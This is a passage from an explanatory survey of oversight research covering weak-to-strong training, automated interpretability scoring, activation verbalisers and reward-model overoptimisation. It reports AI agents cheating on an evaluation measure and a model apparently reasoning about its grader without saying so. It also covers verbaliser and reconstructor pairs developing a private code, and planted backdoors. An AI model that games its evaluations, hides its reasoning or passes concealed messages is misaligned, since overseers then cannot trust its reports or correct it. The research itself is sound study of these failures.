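These averages imply a PGR of about 46%, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the models' size and general ability, not their skill at the task when training starts. The supervisor was initially 4 points more accurate than the student because only the supervisor had trained on the task, so part of the student's improvement may be ordinary learning from a more accurate teacher.

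This replication confirms that the student can outperform its supervisor, but it covered a much narrower range of model sizes than the 2023 experiments, so it provides little evidence about how the gain changes over large differences in scale.

### Disagreement, data and the quality of the teacher

Burns and colleagues had observed that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number. If E is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then under their assumptions

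E(student, truth) ≤ E(supervisor, truth) − E(student, supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student still differs from the supervisor's labels by 0.10 after training, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof is geometric. Each function the student could learn is a point in a convex region, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the region is also in the region. The truth lies inside the region, while the supervisor's labels may lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor's labels. At that point, the directions to the labels and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the student to the truth plus the squared distance from the student to the supervisor, which gives the inequality.

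In other words, the student improves by leaving out the part of the supervisor's error that it can't represent. Disagreement alone doesn't help, because a student that rejected labels at random would disagree often and learn nothing. The assumptions are also quite restrictive. They fit finetuning that changes only a model's last layer, and they require that the student can represent the true answer and finds the best possible fit to the labels. Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version in which the student can only approximate the truth and is trained on a limited sample.

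The theorem doesn't determine whether the gain rises or falls with student size. A larger student may be better able to represent the truth, but also the supervisor's mistakes. If it can match the supervisor exactly, the guaranteed gain is zero.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* found this limit in practice. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models (students) from scratch to match the predictions of other models (teachers), with sizes from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Students larger than their teacher sometimes predicted real text better than it did, but only when they had a limited amount of teacher data. As the researchers increased the data towards 512 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the student's error rose again and approached the teacher's. A larger student can represent whatever function its teacher has learned, so with enough of the teacher's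 predictions it copies the teacher, including its mistakes.

These students had no pretraining, so the amounts of data don't carry over to finetuning. But Burns and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale when accuracy fell within a single pass through the data. Human labels are expensive, which might keep developers below the limit. A model that acts as overseer can produce almost unlimited labels, so developers who rely on one would have to decide when to stop.

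How well the teacher learned also matters. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed how fast error falls as data grows in a simplified kind of model. If the teacher's settings were already optimal, a student trained on its labels couldn't improve on the teacher's rate. If the teacher was suboptimal because it had fitted the noise in its data, a well-tuned student could always improve on that rate, and in some cases the student's error kept falling even when the teacher's did not. This suggests that a student corrects avoidable errors more easily than unavoidable ones. It is unclear how far this applies to human judgement, since people's errors come from many sources that such a model leaves out.

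### The role of pretraining

If the student's knowledge comes from pretraining, a model with little pretraining should not show the effect. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this using copies of two open models saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Supervisors with about a billion parameters labelled which chatbot responses were more helpful or less harmful. The student's size stayed the same, which separates the effect of pretraining from that of parameter count.

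Copies from early in pretraining, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor. With further pretraining, accuracy rose above the supervisor's, then levelled off and fluctuated without a clear trend. Most of the later pretraining therefore brought little further benefit with the same supervisor, which casts some doubt on the idea that supervision will improve automatically as models do. However, 7-billion-parameter models may have had little more to learn about these tasks.

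Yao and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger when a linear probe could read the right answers from the student's internal activity. On the harmlessness data, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation among the Pythia copies. This close relationship is not very surprising, because the students were frozen models with only a linear layer trained on top, so the two measurements differed mainly in their labels.

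Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained mathematically how weak labels could draw out pretrained knowledge. In their small two-layer networks, the strong model starts with an approximate direction for the relevant feature, and training on the weak model's labels is enough to find the exact one. This training also preserves the strong model's knowledge of other tasks, whereas ordinary finetuning on correct labels can destroy related knowledge. They confirmed the results only on synthetic data. The proof also assumes that pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge, so it doesn't show whether this holds for a real model on a task beyond human ability.

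### Supervisors and students that make the same mistakes

Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why the gains differed so much between tasks. Goel and colleagues proposed that a student gains more when it and its supervisor know different things. To test this, they needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure corrects for this:

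similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the two models were actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take each model's stated probabilities into account.

Students gained less on tasks where their mistakes were more similar to the supervisor's (r = −0.85). After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation shrank to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. Much of the original relationship evidently arose because a student with a much better supervisor has more to gain.

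The researchers also divided the test questions by whether the supervisor and a student trained on correct answers got them right. Where only the supervisor was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, which must have come from its own knowledge. Where only the student trained on correct answers was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though some of it could be chance, because training the same model twice never gives exactly the same errors. Still, the result suggests that the usual ceiling, the accuracy of the student trained on correct answers, is too low. A student that combined everything both models knew would have reached 89.2%, about 3 points higher.

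This potential gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of questions and a student could answer 85% correctly from its own knowledge. If their errors are unrelated, the student could correct 85% of the supervisor's errors, or 17% of all questions, and at least one of the two would be right on 97%. If the student's errors all fall on questions the supervisor also gets wrong, the student could correct only 5% of all questions, and at least one of the two would be right on 85%.

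Models' mistakes seem to be growing more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

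If the trend continues, an AI supervisor and its student will increasingly share blind spots, and training on the supervisor's labels will correct fewer of the student's. Model judges would have a related problem, since all nine judges in the same study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

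The evidence for shrinking gains is indirect, though. The 130 models were matched for accuracy, whereas a weak supervisor and its student differ in ability. Goel and colleagues also didn't vary the similarity between models while holding capability constant, so they haven't shown that similarity causes smaller gains. And if the supervisor is a person, the relevant similarity is between the model's mistakes and human ones.

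### Would it work with human supervisors?

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiments may be too easy.

One limitation is that the student may have seen the answers before. Its pretraining text came from people and probably contained questions very like the simple science questions in the language tasks. Nobody has written down answers that are beyond all human ability, so a future model would have to hold such knowledge in a less direct form, which may be harder to draw out. The researchers partly addressed this by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a much better model that had learned from images without labels. The student became substantially more accurate than AlexNet, so the effect doesn't require labelled examples in pretraining, but recognising objects in photographs is still a task people do well.

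The other is that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's. Language models train on an enormous amount of human writing and become very good at predicting what people would say, so predicting a human overseer's answer, mistakes included, could be as easy for them as giving the right answer. The models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting a GPT-2-sized model. Larger students copied fewer errors in those experiments, but the trend could reverse with human labels because larger models are better at predicting people.

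This is probably the most important uncertainty about the method. Burns and colleagues began to study it by simulating different kinds of errors. As expected, gains were larger when the errors were harder to imitate, and the confidence loss could still help when they were easy to imitate. They also suggested a more direct test, in which third graders would label data for the strongest available models.

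The 2023 experiments also stopped once the student had learned to classify answers. Burns and colleagues did not then train another model against a student's reward scores. That model could have overoptimised the scores by exploiting any remaining errors in them.

### Reinforcement learning from weak supervision

Today's models get much of their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested how well this works when the rewards are unreliable. For some problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer, so that training rewarded that mistake.

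Most models learned almost as well as with clean data when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Above that, the results depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models got worse results once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. One Llama model learned wrong mathematics answers about as readily as right ones.

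These models all had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the study compared their pretraining more than their size. The label errors were also spread randomly across the problems, whereas real overseers would make most of their errors on the hardest ones. A model could therefore learn sound reasoning from the correctly labelled problems and apply it to the others, which would be harder if every label on a difficult type of problem were wrong.

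Rewards without any outside check did much worse. Rewarding a model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Another Qwen model improved for a while, then collapsed into giving whatever answer would produce the most agreement. Rewarding a model for being certain led to collapse in every case. The confidence loss in the 2023 experiments also encouraged certainty, but alongside a supervisor's labels, which may have kept the student on task.

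The best predictor of success was whether a model's written reasoning supported its final answer before reinforcement learning began. Rahman and colleagues tried to give a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this property by pretraining it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and finetuning it on worked reasoning. The model then learned under all three kinds of weak supervision they tested: very few examples, answers of which 70% were wrong, and rewards for agreeing with itself. Finetuning on the same problems with the reasoning removed was much less effective. Better pretraining appears to make a model more tolerant of weak supervision, but it has to be the right kind of pretraining, which a larger model may not have had.

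What a strong model learns from a weak teacher also matters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 28.5% to 51.3%. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate this teacher, the larger model's score fell from 56.7% to about 50%, roughly the teacher's level.

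They then tried to transfer only what reinforcement learning had changed. For each possible next token, they compared the small model's probability before and after its training:

signal = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

A positive value means reinforcement learning made the token more likely. Using this value as the reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 63.1%. It also raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which started far above the teacher, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The subtraction removes the tendencies the small model had before reinforcement learning, which don't help a better student.

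This is a promising way to avoid copying a teacher's limitations, but it doesn't by itself solve the problem of weak oversight. The small model had learned from problems whose answers a computer could check. On tasks where the only feedback comes from a fallible overseer, the change in the small model would also include whatever it had learned about pleasing that overseer.

### AI agents that search for better training methods

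Stronger models could also help by inventing better ways to train on weak labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an attempt at this from April 2026. Two researchers first spent seven days adapting four of the most promising existing methods to a pair of small open models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising one of 4 billion. They reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and raised PGR to 0.97 for about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the nine agents all ran Claude Opus 4.6, shared a forum, and could use a server that evaluated their results.

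The supervisor and student stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from the training method. But the agents could keep testing ideas against a score that depends on correct answers, and those answers wouldn't exist for a model whose work nobody can check. Burns and colleagues had also compared their methods with correct answers many times during development, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end to limit the risk of tailoring the methods to the test.

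That risk is greater with agents that search much faster. In a technical post on the same project, Anthropic reported that the agents cheated on the measure in ways the researchers had not anticipated. It concluded that the main difficulty had shifted from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production, so a PGR of 0.97 on one small pair of models is weak evidence that the method would work on a much larger pair.

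## Automated interpretability: explanation quality and the size of the explaining model

Debate, critique and training on weak labels all depend on judging what a model writes. If a model did acceptable work for a bad reason, or deceived its overseer, its outputs, including its written reasoning, might not show it. Interpretability researchers instead look for evidence in the model's internal components. If each component had an accurate plain-language description, an overseer could look for those that respond to, say, signs of being tested, and see when they become active.

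The simplest components are neurons. For each token, a neuron computes a number called its activation, and researchers try to work out what kinds of text make that number high. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so most recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that translate the activity of one layer into a much larger set of units, called features, and back. Training allows only a few features to be active at once, typically under 1%, which encourages each to represent a single concept. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve".

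An autoencoder can have more than 200,000 features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced the first large attempt in 2023, argued that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development" because better models would write better explanations.

### Scoring a description by what it predicts

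"Language models can explain neurons in language models" (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used models in three roles. GPT-4, as the explainer, wrote descriptions of neurons in the subject model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was also the scorer, which tested those descriptions. In an oversight setting, the subject would be the overseen model and the explainer a helper model, while the scorer is a measuring instrument.

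Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the paper, set out the procedure:

1. The subject model reads 50,000 texts, and the researchers record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. The explainer sees the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, with the activations, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. The scorer sees the description and a set of evaluation texts, but not the real activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
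4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Here is an invented example with one six-word text and three possible descriptions.

| | We | met | on | Friday | in | May | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "days and months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.93 |
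| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Predicted from "last word of a sentence" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.29 |

Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, so predicting 10 where the true value is 8 does not lower the score. "Days of the week" scores almost as well as the better description even though it leaves out months, because the strongest activations affect the score most.

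Neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample would contain few cases worth predicting. The main scores therefore came from a mix of random texts and texts that activated the neuron strongly. Bills and colleagues also tested explanations more directly by replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much the subject model's output changed. This test took too much computation for routine use, so they mostly relied on the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which tracked the direct test's results reasonably well.

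### Results in 2023

The average score rose with the explainer's capability, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and that more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.160 in a later sample of 400 of these neurons.

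The low scores were partly due to the neurons, many of which may have no short description. To test this, Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons that would be easier to describe. They started with a random combination, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted it so that its activity better matched the scorer's predictions, and repeated. In layer 10, these combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The explanation method can evidently produce high scores when a component has a simple meaning. But the search changed the component to fit its description, so these scores don't show that the subject model uses the combinations.

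Scores fell sharply as the subject model grew, however, and OpenAI suggested that the later layers of larger models might be harder to explain. If this trend and the explainer trend had both continued, upgrading the two models together would have made the descriptions worse. But both trends were measured on single neurons in models that are now very old, and researchers have since moved to autoencoder features, which changes what the explainer has to describe.

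### Larger explainers, and larger scorers

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) replaced simulation, an older scoring method in which a model predicts a feature's activations, with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a description of the feature and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Half of the texts activate the feature, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5. Detection cost about a sixth as much as the cheapest version of simulation. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

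The researchers showed the explainer 40 short texts for each feature. They first varied the explainer, then kept the descriptions the same and varied the scorer. The table gives median scores.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different explainers** | | | |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
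| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| **Same descriptions, different scorers** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama explainer scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter one on all three measures, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely higher than the larger Llama model. The researchers concluded that the benefit of a larger explainer levels off. However, they had tuned their instructions for Llama, and they acknowledged that Claude might have done better with instructions tuned for it.

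The tests may account for part of the levelling off, because yes-or-no tests such as fuzzing and detection can miss improvements in detail. People's descriptions scored no better than the models' on those two tests, but they scored clearly better on simulation, which requires the scorer to predict how strongly each token activates the feature. This explanation is tentative because the human and simulation figures cover only 100 features.

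The scorer matters about as much as the explainer. Upgrading it from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the scores by the same amounts as upgrading the explainer, with the descriptions unchanged. One set of results may be a copying error, because the 8-billion-parameter results for fuzzing and detection agree in the two comparisons, even in their quartiles. But Paulo and colleagues also state in their text that smaller scorers give lower scores, and Chen provides separate evidence, having scored GPT-4's 2023 descriptions of the same 400 neurons with different models. The average score was 0.125 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.160 with GPT-4 and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model from 2026 that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text.

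Better scorers make it hard to tell whether explanations have improved as models have. A score measures how well a particular scorer can use a description, so the same description scores higher with a better scorer. If a 2026 study reported higher scores than a 2023 study, and each used the best model available at the time as explainer and scorer, the descriptions might be no better. Only comparisons with a fixed scorer can show that the explainer improved. Even those could favour descriptions written in the scorer's own style, as model judges in Goel and colleagues' study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

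A better scorer has some value for oversight, because an overseer also benefits from being able to use a description well. But replacing Llama with Claude as the scorer doesn't make a human overseer better at reading descriptions.

Choosing a better component to describe helped more than upgrading the explainer. In Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder features had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, while the neurons most active on a given token scored between 0.59 and 0.62. Larger autoencoders also did better than smaller ones, though they have more features to check. The choice of examples also mattered. An explainer given only the strongest activations described one feature as concerning buffers that separate or protect things. Given a wider range, it added slang such as "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95.

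### Small explainers trained for the job

A general-purpose model gets no feedback on whether its descriptions are right. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained explainers on such feedback. Each explainer began as a copy of the subject model's chat version and received the feature itself, inserted into its internal activity, rather than example texts. It first learned to imitate descriptions by GPT-4o-mini. It then wrote several candidate descriptions of each feature, and another model wrote texts to match each candidate. The subject model read these texts. Training used the candidate whose texts activated the feature most strongly as the preferred answer, and plausible-sounding candidates that produced weaker activation as rejected answers. The researchers repeated this process once with the improved explainer.

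The main test, generative accuracy, measures how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature it describes. GPT-5.4 mini evaluated every explainer, so differences between their results do not come from a change of scorer.

| Generative accuracy (%), by subject model and layer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer tested | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
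| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer tested | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer tested | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer tested | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer tested | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer tested | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

Specially trained explainers with 8 to 27 billion parameters outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all six comparisons, beating the better of the two by 2.7 to 9.3 points. This suggests that specialised training can make up for a large difference in general capability.

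General capability still mattered on the two smaller subject models, where GPT-5 and Claude beat GPT-4o-mini by 18 to 22 points. This suggests that the benefit of a better explainer had not permanently levelled off at Llama 70B. But on the 27-billion-parameter subject, GPT-5 was 2 points worse than GPT-4o-mini in one layer and 2 points better in the other. That could be another sign that larger subjects are harder to explain, though this subject's autoencoder also had about eight times as many features as Gemma 2 9B's.

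The trained explainers had an advantage on the main test because it measured almost the same thing their training rewarded. Two tests less similar to the training reward measured how well descriptions captured the texts that activate a feature and how well they captured the feature's effect on the subject's output. The trained explainers had the best result in five of six comparisons on each. Rewarding the strongest activation could also favour descriptions that cover a feature's most extreme cases and leave out ordinary ones.

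The experiment doesn't show how performance changes with the explainer's size, because each explainer described a different subject model. The method currently requires the explainer to have the same architecture as its subject. Developers using it would therefore get a larger explainer with each larger model, but would have to pay to train it.

### What a high score can hide

A high score means a scorer could predict activations on a particular set of texts. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4's best descriptions were true in a stricter sense. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they collected one set of sentences with words that fitted the description and another with words that had activated the neuron.

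The neuron activated on 64% of the words that its description implied should activate it (precision), and the description covered 50% of the words that did activate it (recall). For example, the neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this high-scoring group, descriptions with higher scores did not tend to have fewer errors (correlation −0.1).

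The choice of test texts explains how a flawed description can get a high score. Suppose a description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The original scoring used five texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^5 ≈ 0.5%

The error would almost always go unnoticed. An overseer looking for rare behaviour would have the same problem, because a random sample is unlikely to include the cases where the description fails.

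Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their descriptions suggested. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the value from a sentence about another year should change the answer. They found no evidence of such effects. This doesn't prove that the neurons are irrelevant, since a model may spread a concept across many of them, and the researchers doubt that single neurons are the right unit of analysis. But if an overseer switched off the neuron whose description matched a dangerous tendency, that probably wouldn't remove the tendency.

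Autoencoder features don't fully solve this problem. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the subject model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. Across features, descriptions with higher fuzzing scores tended to be slightly worse at predicting the feature's effect on the output. These scores mainly test how well a description predicts what activates a component, but an overseer usually cares most about what the component makes the model do.

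### Scores without descriptions

Chen found in October 2026 that some tests can be passed without reading the description. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small, a very small language model. Most of its positive examples come from a 17-token window cut around the point of strongest activation, so the peak is the middle token in 91.3% of the texts that activate a feature. Negative examples have their marks elsewhere. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over positive and negative examples, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

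Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the website's code, and the version was partly a guess. With randomly placed marks on the negative examples, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, which is not significantly better than the models'. A second shortcut, counting the marks, doesn't depend on their positions and scored 0.969.

The 2023 simulation data had a different flaw, which is that its files list the five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting activity on every token of those five texts gives an average score of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160.

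The scorers could have used these shortcuts, but the data don't show that they did. GPT-4 never saw the order of the files. The middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 fuzzing items for each language model, and the models usually didn't follow it on those items. Chen also tested whether the centring flaw had distorted the comparison between features. Jev's scores ranked 49 features similarly on the Neuronpedia texts and on new texts without the flaw, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so the test did not show that the flaw had changed the ranking.

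Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the Neuronpedia texts to 0.331 on the new ones, though the new texts were also longer and included a different mix of examples. Shuffling the descriptions between features lowered its score on the new texts to 0.013, so the real descriptions do carry information. But it is unsafe to compare scores from different research groups' software, because each builds its test items differently.

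Training makes the flaw more serious. Chen trained a small scorer on the Neuronpedia texts without any descriptions, and it reached 83% of the score of a scorer trained with descriptions. An explainer or scorer optimised for such a test could therefore get better results without helping anyone understand the subject model better.

Nobody knows the correct description of most features, so researchers can't check descriptions against an answer key, as they can with a judge's answers in a debate experiment. Kim and colleagues point out that language models now both write and grade the descriptions, with little human involvement. Different scores often disagree about the same description, and a low score may mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that the feature has none. As a substitute for ground truth, Kim and colleagues use agreement between several explainers and several scores. They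 also rely on human inspection, since a shared bias could make the explainers agree.

### Models that read activations directly, and what they catch

Some newer systems describe a model's internal activity directly instead of explaining individual neurons or features. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models trained together. The verbaliser receives the subject model's internal activity at one point in a text and describes it in ordinary English. The reconstructor receives only that description and is trained to reconstruct the original activity. Closer reconstructions earn a higher reward. This requires no example descriptions of what the activity means, although *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable until both models had first been trained on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text.

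AI developers already use these readers to look for bad behaviour. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they are common in audits of models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases in which the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading. The model's output didn't acknowledge this reasoning, so an overseer reading only the outputs would have missed it.

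The reconstruction score has similar problems. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes how a verbaliser and its reconstructor can develop a private code, in which certain wordings carry information that only the reconstructor can decode. The score then rises even though a human reader learns nothing more. One way to test for this is to give the descriptions to an independently trained reconstructor and check whether the score stays as high. The verbaliser may also simply infer what the subject has been reading and paraphrase it, in which case an overseer would learn nothing that isn't already in the transcript.

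Planting a secret in a model gives researchers a known answer to check explanations against. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models, each trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Verbalisers trained on the original models, before anyone added the secret, stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. An auditor who read the descriptions at several positions would have a good chance of seeing the word, but would still have to recognise it as important among many other descriptions.

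No published study appears to have shown that descriptions with better scores help an overseer catch more bad behaviour. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the descriptions and count what the overseer finds. The closest evidence suggests that scores can improve without the descriptions revealing more bad behaviour. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an earlier finding that reinforcement learning improved the reconstruction score while the descriptions' success at revealing planted behaviours fell or fluctuated. The researcher who found this concluded that much of the reconstruction quality came from sensible summaries of the preceding prompt.

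De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a second mismatch in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write texts that strongly activate a chosen component, and compared these with texts found by searching a large collection. The written texts were worse for describing features. Descriptions based on them covered 38% of the other texts that activated the feature, while descriptions based on the found texts covered 71%.

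The trained model's texts were much better than the search at revealing backdoors, however. These were hidden rules that the researchers had planted in the subject model, such as producing the words "rage, hate, destroy" after a mention of Norway. For backdoors with an ordinary trigger word, the trained model's texts about the component through which the backdoor acted contained at least one of the hidden output words 85% of the time. The search rarely found any, despite its higher description scores. The task was easier than a real audit because the researchers already knew which component to examine. The trained model also never identified triggers that were three-digit codes.

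There is even less evidence on size. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took all their results from a single trained model, so the results don't show whether a larger reader would have found more. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces tests modelled on auditing tasks and tracks how performance on them changes during training. Researchers could also use such tests to compare readers of different sizes on the same subject model.

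## Reward models: how size changes the damage from overoptimisation

A description of a model's component can score higher without telling an overseer more. Reward models can similarly give higher scores to outputs that are no better, and this does more harm because developers train other models to raise those scores.

People can't rate every output that a model produces during training. Developers therefore ask them to compare a limited number of pairs of answers, and train a reward model to predict which answer they preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that

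P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, where a lead of 1 means about a 73% chance of being preferred.

The reward model then replaces the people. Reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling pushes another model, the policy, towards outputs with high scores. This usually improves the outputs at first. But the reward model overrates some answers, and the harder a developer selects for its score, the more of those answers they get. Eventually true quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

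### A gold model in place of people

Tracking this decline with human raters would take a huge number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the human. Their experiment at OpenAI worked as follows:

1. The "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers to ordinary user requests. The higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one.
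2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning.
4. They recorded the gold score of the resulting outputs, which played no part in the optimisation. They set the policy's average gold score at the start to 0 and measured changes in standard deviations.

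One of the requests was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's highest-scoring answer was a sponge with N = 10 and a description of a tornado with N = 100. Between the two answers, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### Two curves and their peaks

Comparing results requires a measure of how far optimisation has moved the policy. Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. To calculate it, take answers from the optimised policy, find how much more likely each one is under that policy than under the original, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Identical policies have a KL divergence of 0. The formulas use its square root, d, as the distance travelled. For best-of-N, the divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

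KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

All logarithms here are natural ones. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R, averaged over many requests, followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and its predictions remained accurate when they tested it with N up to 60,000.

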